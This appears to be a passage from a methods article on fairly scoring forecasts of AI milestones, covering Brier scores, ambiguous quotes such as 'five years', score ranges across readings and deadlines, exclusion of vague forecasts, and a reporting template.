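The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, so the rules can still be settled beforehand. The superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists was 1%, and the AI experts' was 9%. If he has, the Brier scores will be 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts, compared with 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he hasn't. Scoring these answers doesn't require a curve because they are already probabilities for a stated year.

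The plan should also name the question that will be scored, because participants gave different answers to similar questions. Hadshar reports that AI experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, while superforecasters gave 20.5%. In a survey after the tournament, the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 13% to AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to be a full substitute for human labour or to change the economy as deeply. If both events happen, the experts' Brier score will be better by 0.34 on the first question and 0.12 on the second. The comparison is also uneven because five AI experts answered the first question and 23 answered the second.

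### Publishing the range

The analyst can score every defensible reading and publish the results instead of relying on one rule. In the opening example, the head's score ranges from 0.254 to 0.41 and the survey's from 0.271 to 0.41. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so they don't show whether the head or the survey was more accurate.

The ranges alone can hide a clear result, though. Imagine that two laboratory heads gave single dates for the same four milestones, one saying "five years" and the other "ten years", and that only one milestone had arrived after six years. With a constant hazard, the scores are:

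| Both dates read as | "Five years" | "Ten years" |
|---|---|---|
| Medians | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 90% deadlines | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The ranges overlap, since 0.44 is worse than 0.29, but only if one head gave a median and the other a deadline. Whenever the analyst reads both quotes the same way, "ten years" scores better. The analyst should therefore publish the scores in pairs and mark which pairs use the same reading for both people.

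The argument against publishing a range is that someone has to decide which readings are defensible. Reading "five years" as certainty of arrival by year five would give the head a Brier score of 0.50 and an infinite logarithmic score. If critics can add extreme readings without limit, they can overturn any result. The analyst should therefore base each reading on the wording of the quote and justify it in one line. For example, "By 2030, I'm sure of it" supports a deadline reading, but "around 2030" doesn't.

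Judging the head and the survey by how many pairings each wins would also be a mistake. The head wins two of the four pairings in the opening table, the survey wins one, and one is a tie. Adding a gamma curve for the survey would create two more pairings without adding any evidence about who forecasts better.

### Checking every deadline

The opening example scored only year six. Suppose one milestone arrived in year four and the other in year six. With the head's date read as a median and the survey fitted with a lognormal, the probabilities at each deadline are:

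| End of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share arrived | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Head | 13% | 24% | 34% | 43% | 50% | 56% |
| Survey | 0% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 27% | 35% |
| More accurate | Survey | Survey | Survey | Survey | Survey | Head |

The head won only because the forecasts were compared at year six. Over all six deadlines, the survey does better, with Brier scores totaling 0.66 against the head's 0.91. The survey is also ahead in years one to five in the other three pairings, assuming a constant hazard before the head's 90% deadline. The analyst can therefore say with some confidence that the survey was more accurate about the early years, though there is no clear winner at year six.

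If one group scores better at every deadline, it scores better under any weighting of those deadlines, so the analyst doesn't have to defend choosing one year. This rarely happens when forecasters are closely matched. The method also needs a whole probability curve from people who may have stated only one date, and the analyst supplies most of the early part of that curve. In this example, the survey's probability for the first year comes from a lognormal tail below the survey's lowest percentile.

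Six wins would not be six pieces of evidence either, because the same two arrivals settle the whole table.

### Leaving out vague forecasts

The simplest response to an ambiguous quote is to drop it. The remaining scores then contain less guesswork, and readers can check them more easily. But in the opening example, dropping the quote would remove the head and leave nobody to compare with the survey.

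Partial exclusion can be worse. Suppose the head had added "I'm 90% sure" to two of his four predictions, and the analyst keeps only those. The analyst must then rescore the survey on the same two milestones. If they are the two that arrived, the head scores 0.01 and the survey 0.42. If they are the two that didn't, he scores 0.81 and the survey 0.13. In public debate the remaining sample is unlikely to be random, because people who care about being judged fairly state their probabilities more often than people who don't.

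Analysts should exclude forecasts of vague events, such as "AI will transform science", because there is no outcome to score. They should keep forecasts where only the probability is vague, as in "five years", because they can try several readings and see whether the result changes. They should also report how many forecasts they left out from each group of forecasters.

These methods work best together. The rule fixed in advance gives the main score, rescoring under the other readings and deadlines shows how far that score can be trusted, and exclusion is for forecasts that have no outcome.

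### A reporting template

The table below lists what an analyst should publish with a comparison. The entries are for the four-milestone example in which one milestone arrives in year four and another in year six.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Milestones | Four, chosen before scoring, including the two that haven't arrived |
| Outcome rule | The same written rule for both sides, with a named judge |
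| Forecasters and dates | One laboratory head and the median answers of a survey, from the same week |
| Forecasts left out | None on either side |
| Main conversion rule | Quotes are medians with a constant hazard; a lognormal joins the survey's two points |
| When the rule was fixed | Before anyone compared the forecasts with the outcomes |
| Other readings | "Five years" as a 90% deadline; survey rounded down |
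| Missing answers | None; otherwise, the number in each group and how they were treated |
| Combining people | The survey is a crowd and the head is one person, so the survey has an advantage |
| Main score | Brier at six years: head 0.254, survey 0.271 |
| Range at six years | Head 0.254 to 0.41, survey 0.271 to 0.41, with all four pairings shown |
| Every deadline | Survey ahead in years one to five under all pairings; year six depends on the reading |
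| Baseline | 50% on everything scores 0.25 at year six and beats both |
| Margin of error | Too large to rank skill, since there are only four milestones |

The analyst should also publish the original wording of every quote, the individual survey answers where privacy allows, and the code or spreadsheet that turns them into probabilities. Anyone who prefers a different conversion can then rescore the forecasts.

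A summary of this example might say that survey respondents were more accurate than the laboratory head about the first five years, but that the result for the sixth year depends on what he meant by "five years". If there is room for only one number, the total score over all six deadlines is better than the score at year six, because it doesn't depend on which year the analyst happened to check.
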